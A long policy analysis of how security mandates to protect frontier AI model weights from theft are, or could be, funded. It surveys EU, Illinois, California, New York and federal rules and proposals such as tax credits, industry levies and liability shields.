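Every signatory must plan for roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3. The Code's third draft, from March 2025, had named SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each developer define its own goal. The duty could still become more demanding if a foreign intelligence service were known to be after a model. The Commission could then argue that defenses designed only for criminals were inadequate, but it would have to win that argument against a company that had followed the Commission's own Code.

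The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. A developer's duty to protect a model ends when the developer publishes the weights. The Code therefore does not reduce the price pressure from free models.

### What developers said about the European burden

Industry critics called many of the commitments in an early draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice overly prescriptive or duplicative, and warned that redundant duties could take resources away from safety work. Meta refused to sign the final Code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which requires spending on guards and engineers, and criticized other parts of the Code as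 harmful to innovation.

One reason may be that companies had already committed to similar measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading developers had voluntarily adopted, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's measures. It is awkward for a company to complain about the cost of a rule that matches its own published commitment.

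Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the security chapter costs. The objections were mostly about paperwork, rigid rules and legal risk, which public funding would not have removed.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

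From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or taking "unreleased model weights". The version that the state Senate passed sets no minimum level of protection and names no type of attacker. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the signed act, doesn't mention a minimum level or a type of attacker either.

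The law requires a developer to carry out whatever it has published, but the developer decides what to publish. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee) describes this as a duty to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, which is true only in that sense. A company that promises to stop opportunistic hackers and does so has obeyed the law, while one that promises to stop state-backed groups and falls slightly short faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has violated the law before.

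A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less. But the fines are too small to matter much to a company with billions in revenue, and customers and reporters could criticize a weak framework on the company's website. They won't see the whole framework, though, because the law allows a developer to redact whatever it needs to for its own cybersecurity.

The word "unreleased" might also narrow the duty. It most likely means weights that the developer has not published for download, including those behind a commercial service. But the law also uses "release date" for the day a model becomes available, so a developer could argue that the duty ends when it starts selling access.

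Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. Theft of weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule. The law's definition of property damage also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares, although that could be a developer's largest loss. The law mainly addresses models that escape human control or help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

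### Audits and fees that the developers pay

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of large AI developers. Starting in 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company with modest security could pass every year by describing that security honestly in its framework. The audit could still reveal a large gap between what a developer promises and what it does. The Pentagon's inspector general found such gaps among defense contractors that attested to their own security.

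No official estimate of the audit's cost seems to exist. For comparison, the Defense Department estimated that an outside CMMC assessment of a larger contractor would cost $117,768. If an Illinois audit cost a hundred times as much, the annual bill would be about $11.8 million. That would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer with $60 billion in revenue and 2.4 percent for one just above the $500 million threshold.

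Audit prices may depend on how many auditors are available. Latham & Watkins expects a limited number at first, because ordinary auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Critics of the CMMC program say a shortage of assessors raised prices there. An AI developer can afford scarce auditors more easily than a machine shop can, but it also has to worry about outsiders seeing its secrets. The law lets it require auditors to work on its premises without taking notes or copies.

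The state agency that administers the law must also charge each large developer its share of the yearly cost of oversight, plus any earlier shortfall. Electricity customers fund NERC in a similar way, but AI developers have no guarantee that they can recover the charge from their customers. If ten developers split a hypothetical $5 million budget equally, each would owe $500,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a developer at the law's revenue threshold. Illinois taxpayers would pay nothing as long as the agency collects what it is owed.

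The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by a technology vendor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, compared AI to the "Wild Wild West" and argued for safeguards before a preventable catastrophe. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) described the law as transparency and accountability standards modeled on those of California and New York.

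Legislators had little reason to object to the cost. Latham & Watkins told clients that a developer already prepared for the California and New York laws would need no significant new spending for more than a year. The vote is good evidence that lawmakers will pass a cheap duty without funding it, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a duty that cost billions.

### California and New York

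Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, with the same core definitions and thresholds.

California's SB 53, the first of these laws, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, but they need no outside audit. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025 and said the bill would formalize practices that many frontier developers already followed. The company had a commercial reason to welcome a rule that stopped competitors from abandoning those practices.

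New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law more closely, but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations. Developers must renew their registration with the state every two years. Opponents of the California and New York bills mostly argued that regulation would slow innovation and subject companies to different rules in each state, not that securing model weights would cost too much.

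| Law | Security duty | Attackers it names | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | Adequate protection, toward a goal the developer sets | Under the Code, insiders and outsiders without state backing | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15m if higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow practices for unreleased weights | None | $1m |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | None | $1m, then $3m |
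| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a similar framework, with a yearly audit | None | $1m, then $3m |

### A stricter California bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable security precautions, including against "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually means state-backed hacking groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

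The bill contained no money for those precautions, but both houses passed it. Newsom's veto does not show that funding was the obstacle. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and training cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. Developers who opposed it focused on legal liability and the effect on innovation. The bill's security requirement was also weaker than SL5, because a precaution can be reasonable without stopping a major intelligence service's highest-priority operation. A court would probably have weighed the precaution's cost against the risk.

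### The limits of a revenue threshold

All three state laws protect small companies with a $500 million revenue threshold instead of a subsidy. That works while the security duty is cheap. The low estimate for stronger security is $240 million a year, or 48 percent of revenue for a developer at the threshold. The middle estimate, $3 billion a year, is six times that developer's revenue.

These figures are too high for most smaller developers, which would have fewer data centers to protect but would still have to pay the fixed costs.

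Lawmakers could raise the threshold, but keeping a $3 billion cost below 5 percent of revenue would mean exempting every developer that earns less than $60 billion, which is most of the industry. A company can train a model worth stealing long before it earns that much, so foreign intelligence services would have an obvious reason to target exempt developers. Lawmakers who want a strict mandate would therefore have to accept weaker protection at smaller developers, let some of them go out of business, or find money for them.

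### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries among the order's aims, but the order's instructions mostly deal with government computer systems and attacks that people might carry out using AI.

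The order told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version had allowed 90 days, and quotes Politico's description of the change as a victory for the industry. The order also states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models.

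The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access. These conditions seem intended to protect a model while officials are testing it, not the copies in the developer's own data centers. The order offers developers no money for their own defenses, though it directs the budget office to look for existing grants that could support tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

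The framework itself may include more, but the public cannot check. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent the president a letter in September asking him to publish the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on October 13 and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Late that month, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was still working out the government's relationship with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

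The government has also imposed costs on developers without a new law. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties challenged the controls' legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued.

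### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

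The accord covers cybersecurity mainly as something a model might threaten. The signers promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four commitments mentions model weights or their theft, so a developer could keep all four and still have its best model stolen.

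The accord's signers agreed to meet and set standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense to write the commitments into law as the technology develops. For now they have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Each company pays for its own controls and audits, and no company has to meet a particular level of security.

### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would make the government's review of models mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would check whether the model could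 help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

The NSA would have 30 days and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argued that outside testing companies lack the capacity and security clearances to do this work.

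A full 60-day review could cost a developer more than the security measures. On the earlier high-end estimate, a two-month delay to Anthropic's growth might reduce its revenue by about $20 billion over the following year. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because a developer could run the review alongside its own final tests and keep selling its existing models. The developer would still bear any remaining loss.

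The bill concerns what a model can do, and MeriTalk's account of it describes no rule on how well the developer must secure the weights. A review before release would also come too late if someone stole the model during training.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, comes closer to a security mandate. Large developers would publish frameworks that include their security procedures, and outside organizations overseen by the Commerce Department would audit them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported that the audits would be twice a year and that penalties could reach $1 million a day. At that rate, a full year of violations could cost $365 million, far more than the Illinois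 maximum but only about an eighth of the $3 billion middle estimate for stronger security.

The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for three years for a standards center in the Commerce Department, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The center would write voluntary security guidelines for AI, and none of the funding is meant to pay for developers' defenses.

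The bill's most disputed feature was a three-year ban on state laws that regulate the development of AI models, which could suspend much of what Illinois, California and New York require. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Civil society and labor groups also criticized the ban, so the draft's reception is weak evidence of whether Congress would accept an unfunded security duty.

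A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress had one section on cybersecurity standards for frontier developers and another authorizing appropriations, but it did not become law. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys. That framework could become demanding, but it would bind developers only as a condition of selling to the department.

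A bill that Rep. Josh Gottheimer and three colleagues introduced in June 2025 would direct the NSA to write an AI security playbook to defend American technology against foreign adversaries, according to his office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). PYMNTS reported that the guidance would cover model weight protection, insider threats and counterintelligence. Following the playbook would be voluntary, so Congress would not have to decide who should pay for it.

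## Proposals for funding a security mandate on AI developers

As of late 2026, no law required AI developers to defend their models against the most capable states, so every way of funding such a requirement was still a proposal. Some proposals have detailed designs and prominent backers, while others are little more than analogies with electric utilities. Depending on the design, taxpayers, customers, investors or the people an AI system harms could pay.

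### A tax credit for security research

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began urging Republicans to add a tax credit to that year's budget package. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposed letting developers claim 25 percent of their spending on AI security research and responsible development. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

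A developer would have to spend more on this research than it had the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where security required them, and maintain a public policy on how it would add safeguards as its models became more capable. Eligible research covers eight areas, including protection against unauthorized access and fairness between users.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the credit with a fictional developer that has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The credit is a quarter of that spending, or $10 million. An ordinary credit would cut the company's tax bill by the full $10 million, but Haykel describes the amount as income exempt from tax, which would save the company only $2.1 million at the 21 percent federal rate. Congress would have to specify which version it meant, because the ordinary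 credit is worth almost five times as much.

The growth condition is also ambiguous. Haykel's example applies the 25 percent to all of the year's qualifying research, but Congress could limit it to the increase over the previous year.

| Year | Qualifying research | Credit on all of it | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40m | Depends on the year before | Depends on the year before |
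| 2 | $50m | $12.5m | $2.5m |
| 3 | $50m | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $60m | $15.0m | $2.5m |

A developer that keeps a good program at the same size gets nothing. If the credit applied to all the research, a company could also gain by bunching its spending. Spending $30 million one year and $70 million the next would earn $17.5 million in the second year, while spending $50 million each year would earn nothing in the second.

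Guards, analysts and shielded buildings mostly cost about the same every year, and they aren't research. The credit could help a developer invent a better way to limit the data leaving a weight enclave, but it would not cover the cost of running the enclave. If Congress dropped the growth condition and widened the credit to cover all security costs in the middle estimate of $3 billion a year, the Treasury would pay $750 million a year for each developer with costs that high, and the developer would pay the remaining $2.25 billion.

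A credit is also worth little to a company that owes no tax. It would therefore help OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic, less than Google and Meta, which make large taxable profits and could use it immediately. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the Treasury pays cash, or letting a developer sell it to a company that does owe tax. If a buyer paid $9 million for a $10 million credit, it would gain $1 million.

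Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, defends a similar credit by citing the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Those companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers likewise have the resources but use them for other things, noting that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured and gave it 1 to 2 percent. That argument suits voluntary research, but once a law requires a security measure, the developer has to buy it with or without the credit, so the credit only moves part of the cost to taxpayers.

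Arbel's most serious worry about research subsidies is that officials will struggle to tell safety work from work that makes models more capable. He would use attestations and audits to separate the two. He also proposes a credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, perhaps 10 percent of the price. On $60 billion of certified sales, the credit would cost the Treasury $6 billion, twice the middle estimate for one developer's security. Developers could capture some of the credit by raising their prices.

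A credit is politically easier than a rule. Axios reported during the 2025 campaign that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation and would probably find financial incentives more acceptable. But Congress passed its budget package that July without the credit, and no later bill appears to have adopted it.

### Government-owned secure data centers

Nevo proposes that the government build secure facilities that developers cannot easily buy. The Defense or Energy Department would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, then fund small prototypes that run finished models but do not carry out their main training. Engineers could use the prototypes to test the security technology and train staff. A prototype could also house, in an emergency, a model that turned out after training to be important to national security.

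Full-scale construction would follow, which Nevo estimates would cost "tens of billions." The government would own the buildings, and partnerships with private companies would run them, following the model of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Taxpayers would pay for construction but could recover much of the money through rent. At the middle estimate of a 30 percent premium, a gigawatt of secure capacity would cost about $11 billion a year. If the government charged developers the rate for ordinary capacity, taxpayers would cover $2.55 billion of that. If no developer moved in, they would pay the whole $11 billion.

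A project of this size would not have room for the whole industry, since tens of billions might buy only one or two sites as large as OpenAI's in Abilene. Officials would have to choose which companies or models got the space, and the developers left out could reasonably complain that the government had picked a winner. The choice also matters for safety, because economic models of an AI race suggest that helping a developer only slightly more careful than its rivals can make an accident more likely.

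The plan would not cover copies of the weights that a developer keeps elsewhere, its own offices and staff, or revenue it loses while working inside a closed network. Developers might also hesitate to put their most valuable asset in a building that the government owns. The government abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and as a landlord it would have more ways to intervene.

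Other parts of Nevo's plan would cost less and help every developer. Teams from the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would run test attacks on important AI systems four times a year, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy. Federal agencies would also help screen staff and share intelligence about threats. Developers can't buy these services, so providing them publicly wouldn't replace spending a company had already planned. Government testing teams already help defense contractors for free, according to the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025).

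### The same rule for every rival

Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid and patients' health records. The government or an industry body created each one, in most cases because it thought companies would not protect themselves well enough without a common standard. Nevo makes the same argument about AI developers. A common rule would remove their fear of going first if each one trusted the regulator to enforce it on the others.

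Chemical manufacturers, cloud providers and shops that take payment cards sell in competitive markets, where nobody guarantees that they will recover the cost of security. The RAND study is therefore useful evidence that common standards can bind competitive industries without public funding. It is weaker evidence that the standards work, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which regimes protect best. The chemical rules are also no longer enforceable, because Congress let their legal authority expire in 2023.

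Mitch and colleagues sketch a mandatory AI security regime called SAFE-AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would submit security plans to an institute in the Commerce Department and undergo regular audits and government-run test attacks. The institute could fine a developer, publicize its failures or suspend its training runs until it fixed those failures. Smaller developers would have lighter duties.

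Even this regime might fall short of SL5. Its aims include stopping state-backed attackers, but its standards would generally match RAND's SL3 and SL4. The study proposes the equivalent of SL5 only for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data, under a separate, voluntary scheme that would certify developers for government work. A third design relies on an industry consortium, which Mitch and colleagues expect to set weaker standards so that companies will join.

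Developers would pay for the security under all of these designs. Mitch and colleagues rate the mandatory version highest for protection and worst for the burden on industry. They propose fines that start at $100,000 and could reach $10 million plus $5 million a day for the worst violations. They also suggest capping the total at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2 percent. For a developer with $60 billion in revenue, that cap would be $1.2 billion, well below the $3 billion middle estimate for the cost of security, so the developer could save money by paying the fine every year. The power to suspend training would therefore matter much more than the fines.

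A security mandate needs a funded regulator even if it gives companies no money. Between 2010 and 2023, the federal office that enforces health-records rules lost 30 percent of its investigative staff while complaints and breaches rose sharply. The federal program that approves cloud services for government use fell so far behind that some agencies used uncertified providers. Most developers could not tell whether an understaffed AI regulator was checking their rivals, and the main benefit of a common rule depends on their knowing that it is.

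OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) called for a federal law requiring companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. Developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year and report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. OpenAI treats these as the companies' own duties, but it asks Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, and to let CAISI give grants to organizations that assess developers.

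OpenAI supports a federal law that would build on those in California, New York and Illinois. None of the state laws sets a minimum level of protection, so this support is only modest evidence that OpenAI would accept an unfunded SL5 duty. In return, it wants Congress to override state rules on the same risks, which would save it some compliance costs.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, comes closer to requiring a judgment on whether a developer's security is good enough. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, large developers would have to publish a framework that covers the security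 of their weights and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would also have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

The earlier draft applied the requirement to every large frontier developer, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The narrower version would spare smaller companies from hiring a licensed verifier, but companies in the top tier could still have to spend a large share of their revenue if verifiers demand strong security. For a company just over the $5 billion line, the low estimate of $240 million a year is about 5 percent of revenue, and the middle estimate of $3 billion is 60 percent.

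The newsletter's main concern is that a shortage of verifiers could hold back new companies as effectively as a ban. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, to study the market for verifiers every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer has said that outside audits alone aren't enough, and he wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. In *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules, Tam noted that the federal proposals had not yet become law.

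### An industry levy

Developers could also pay into a common fund, as the companies that deliver electricity do for NERC. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by AI developers, with independent experts holding most of the board seats. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organization that regulates stockbrokers under government oversight.

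Developers would initially volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and passing the review could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Start-ups and universities would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, instead wants a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

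The fund would pay to test whether a model could assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or deceive people. TechCentral's account does not mention checking how well a developer protects its model weights, though the same body could also check that.

Such a levy would be small. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, spends about £66 million (roughly $90 million) a year, while its American counterpart gets $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, a 0.1% levy on their revenue would raise about $108 million a year.

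A shared fund would also change who the evaluators answer to. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would let developers pay outside evaluators from a government registry as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objected that such payments could still create a conflict of interest. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed. If the fund assigned and paid the evaluators, a developer could not replace a strict one, although the industry might still press for a smaller budget.

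A much larger levy could pay for the developers' own security. None of the plans above includes one, so this example is only an extrapolation from how NERC collects its budget. Suppose a developer with $60 billion in revenue needs $3 billion a year for security, and a rival with $2 billion in revenue needs $500 million. They pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund reimburses both for their security spending.

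| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60bn | $2bn |
| Security cost | $3.00bn | $0.50bn |
| Payment into the fund | $3.39bn | $0.11bn |
| Payment as a share of revenue | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Gain or loss from pooling | −$0.39bn | +$0.39bn |

Without the fund, security would cost the small developer a quarter of its revenue and might drive it out of business. The levy would also be easier to pass on to customers than the fixed cost of security, because it would rise with each sale and every rival would pay it too.

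The large developer would have good reason to oppose this arrangement, since it would pay $390 million a year to keep a competitor in business. Pooling would also weaken control over spending, because each extra dollar the small developer spent would cost it only about three cents. Someone would have to review its purchases as strictly as a utility commission does. Developers outside the United States would not contribute unless Congress made payment a condition of selling to American customers.

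The fund could instead charge riskier companies more. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank customers' savings, bases its charges to banks partly on their risk. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests a comparable formula for AI developers, based on computing power, model size and revenue. Those measures indicate how much damage a company's models might do, but not how well the company protects them. To reward security, the formula would also need the results of an independent security test.

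### Protection from lawsuits

Governments can reward developers for meeting a standard without spending public money by limiting their legal liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that the government license private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that met its certifier's standard would be protected from lawsuits by people harmed when customers misused its models. Certifiers would compete on cost and method, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

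Ball would certify the whole company instead of individual models. That suits security, because a thief can choose the worst-protected copy of any model worth stealing.

The developer would still pay for its security, and victims would lose some of their chances of compensation. The trade's appeal to developers depends on how much they expect to lose in court. If a developer sees a 1 percent chance each year of a $20 billion judgment that the protection would prevent, the protection is worth about $200 million a year. That nearly covers the low estimate of $240 million for stronger security. To justify the $3 billion estimate on this basis alone, the developer would have to see a 15 percent chance each year.

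The protection in Ball's proposal also covers the wrong kind of harm for a security mandate, because it concerns misuse by customers rather than theft of the weights by a foreign intelligence service. Such a theft may harm the public without giving any individual a clear reason to sue. Ball's list of possible safeguards, which he says is incomplete, covers hidden weaknesses in training data and attempts to trick models into ignoring their rules, but it does not mention protecting weights. A certifier could add that requirement, but developers could then decline to apply for certification.

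Friedman proposes that when an AI developer causes more damage than it can pay for, other AI developers cover the rest. He argues that the threat of a lawsuit deters a company less once the damage exceeds what it can pay, so a developer may ignore the worst outcomes. One of his comparisons is Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage. If a developer caused a disaster on that scale and could pay only $50 billion, its rivals would owe the other $75 billion, and a rival with a fifth of their combined risk would pay $15 billion.

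Developers would then have a financial reason to check each other's safety and share useful tools. The same incentive could apply to security if courts held a developer responsible for what a thief did with its model. Friedman acknowledges that the incentive disappears if courts rarely find any developer liable. He adds that companies might take more risks if they expected their rivals to help pay, and considers making a company exhaust its own resources before its rivals contribute.

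OpenAI has said that liability rules should not give developers blanket protection from responsibility for severe harms. Plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups would probably agree. Developers that expect many lawsuits would have the most reason to support Ball's plan, but they could also have the most work to do to qualify.

### Approved prices, as for a utility

The closest equivalent to utility cost recovery would be for a public commission to approve a price for each developer's service that covers its prudent costs, including security. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for applying parts of utility law to the AI industry, such as duties to treat customers equally, which don't require a regulator to set prices. The bills before Congress in 2026 dealt mainly with audits, pre-release reviews and taxes.

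An AI developer's customers, unlike a utility's, could leave for a rival or a free model if a commission approved a higher price. To prevent that, the commission would have to set prices for all sellers, including foreign services, or limit the number of sellers.

Setting prices from costs would also disrupt the market for reasons unrelated to security. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3 percent of its revenue, so a price increase of about 3 percent would have covered its costs if it kept all its customers. OpenAI's reported loss would have required an increase of about 135 percent. If a commission approved both increases, many of OpenAI's customers would move to Anthropic. If it refused OpenAI's increase, OpenAI would keep relying on investors to cover the rest of its costs.

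Prices in this market fall much faster than a commission can hold hearings. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. Suppose a developer files to charge $10 for a block of text that costs $10 to produce, and the hearing takes a year. By then the cost may be $1. Customers would overpay for another year or buy from a rival. If the developer lowered its price voluntarily, it would not have needed the commission.

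The commission would also have to decide whether a $30 billion data center was prudent in an industry where nobody knows next year's demand. A guaranteed return on that investment would reward developers for building more, which could speed up the race that worries supporters of a mandate. Large developers might like the stability, but customers and new companies would have the most to lose.

Price regulation would suit a secure data center better than a chatbot. If the country had only one SL5 site and the law required the most sensitive models to be kept there, their developers would have no alternative. A regulator could then set a rent that covered the site's prudent costs, including the security premium, as FERC does for a transmission line. Every developer required to use the site would pay the same rate per megawatt.

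### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who pays in the end | Are all rivals bound? | Is the cost of delay covered? | What checks waste? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Taxpayers pay up to 25% of eligible research; developers pay the rest | No | No | Tax audits and published findings |
| Government data centers | Taxpayers, minus any rent | Only if the law requires their use | No | Congress's budget process and federal auditors |
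| Common standards without funding | Investors at first; customers share some of it later | Yes, within the law's reach | No, but the rivals it covers slow down together | Developers spend their own money |
| Industry levy | Developers, which pass much of it to customers | Yes, if payment is compulsory | No | The fund's board and its government overseer |
| Protection from lawsuits | Developers, and victims who can no longer sue | No | Only if the protection is worth more than the security costs | Developers spend their own money |
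| Utility-style prices | Customers, if they cannot leave | Only if every seller's price is regulated | No | Prudence review |

Delay is the hardest cost to cover because nobody can observe the revenue a developer would have earned without the security rule. A company that had fallen behind for other reasons could blame the rule and claim the most money.

Congress could also combine the proposals. It could require every developer to meet a common standard, charge the industry for inspections and provide government testing teams for free. A refundable credit could help developers too small to pay the remaining costs, and Congress could set its size after seeing actual compliance costs.

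### Should taxpayers subsidize companies this valuable?

Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion in 2026, so many voters would ask why it needed help paying for security. Congress was more inclined to tax AI companies than to subsidize them. That August, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill to tax developers on their revenue or on the amount of text their systems take in, whichever raised more. The money would create jobs for people who lose work to AI, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). Casar said he did not want people to go without work "just so a few billionaires can become trillionaires". Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reported that members of both parties were calling for more regulation of the industry, with proposals that included heavy taxes.

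OpenAI could not spend its valuation, and it was still losing money. But its investors had chosen to fund those losses in return for a share of future profits, and they could also fund security.

The best argument for public money is that much of the benefit goes to the public. In the earlier example, a $3 billion program was worth $500 million to the developer and another $4.5 billion to everyone else. The developer would adopt it voluntarily if taxpayers paid $2.5 billion, and the public would gain $2 billion on net. The company's wealth doesn't affect that calculation. But a mandate would produce the same protection without the $2.5 billion subsidy, so the argument supports a subsidy only where Congress can't pass a mandate or a developer can't survive one.

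There is a risk that a subsidy would replace money developers had already budgeted for security. Congress could reduce that risk by paying for results instead of reimbursing expenses. A government team could try to steal a test file that stands in for the model weights, and the developer would receive a payment only if the team failed. Officials could see whether a staged attack succeeded, whereas FERC said nobody could count deterred attacks.

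Congress could also lend the money or provide it in exchange for shares in the company, so that taxpayers would gain if the protected models became very profitable. A developer that could borrow privately on similar terms might decline the offer, in which case it probably didn't need the subsidy.
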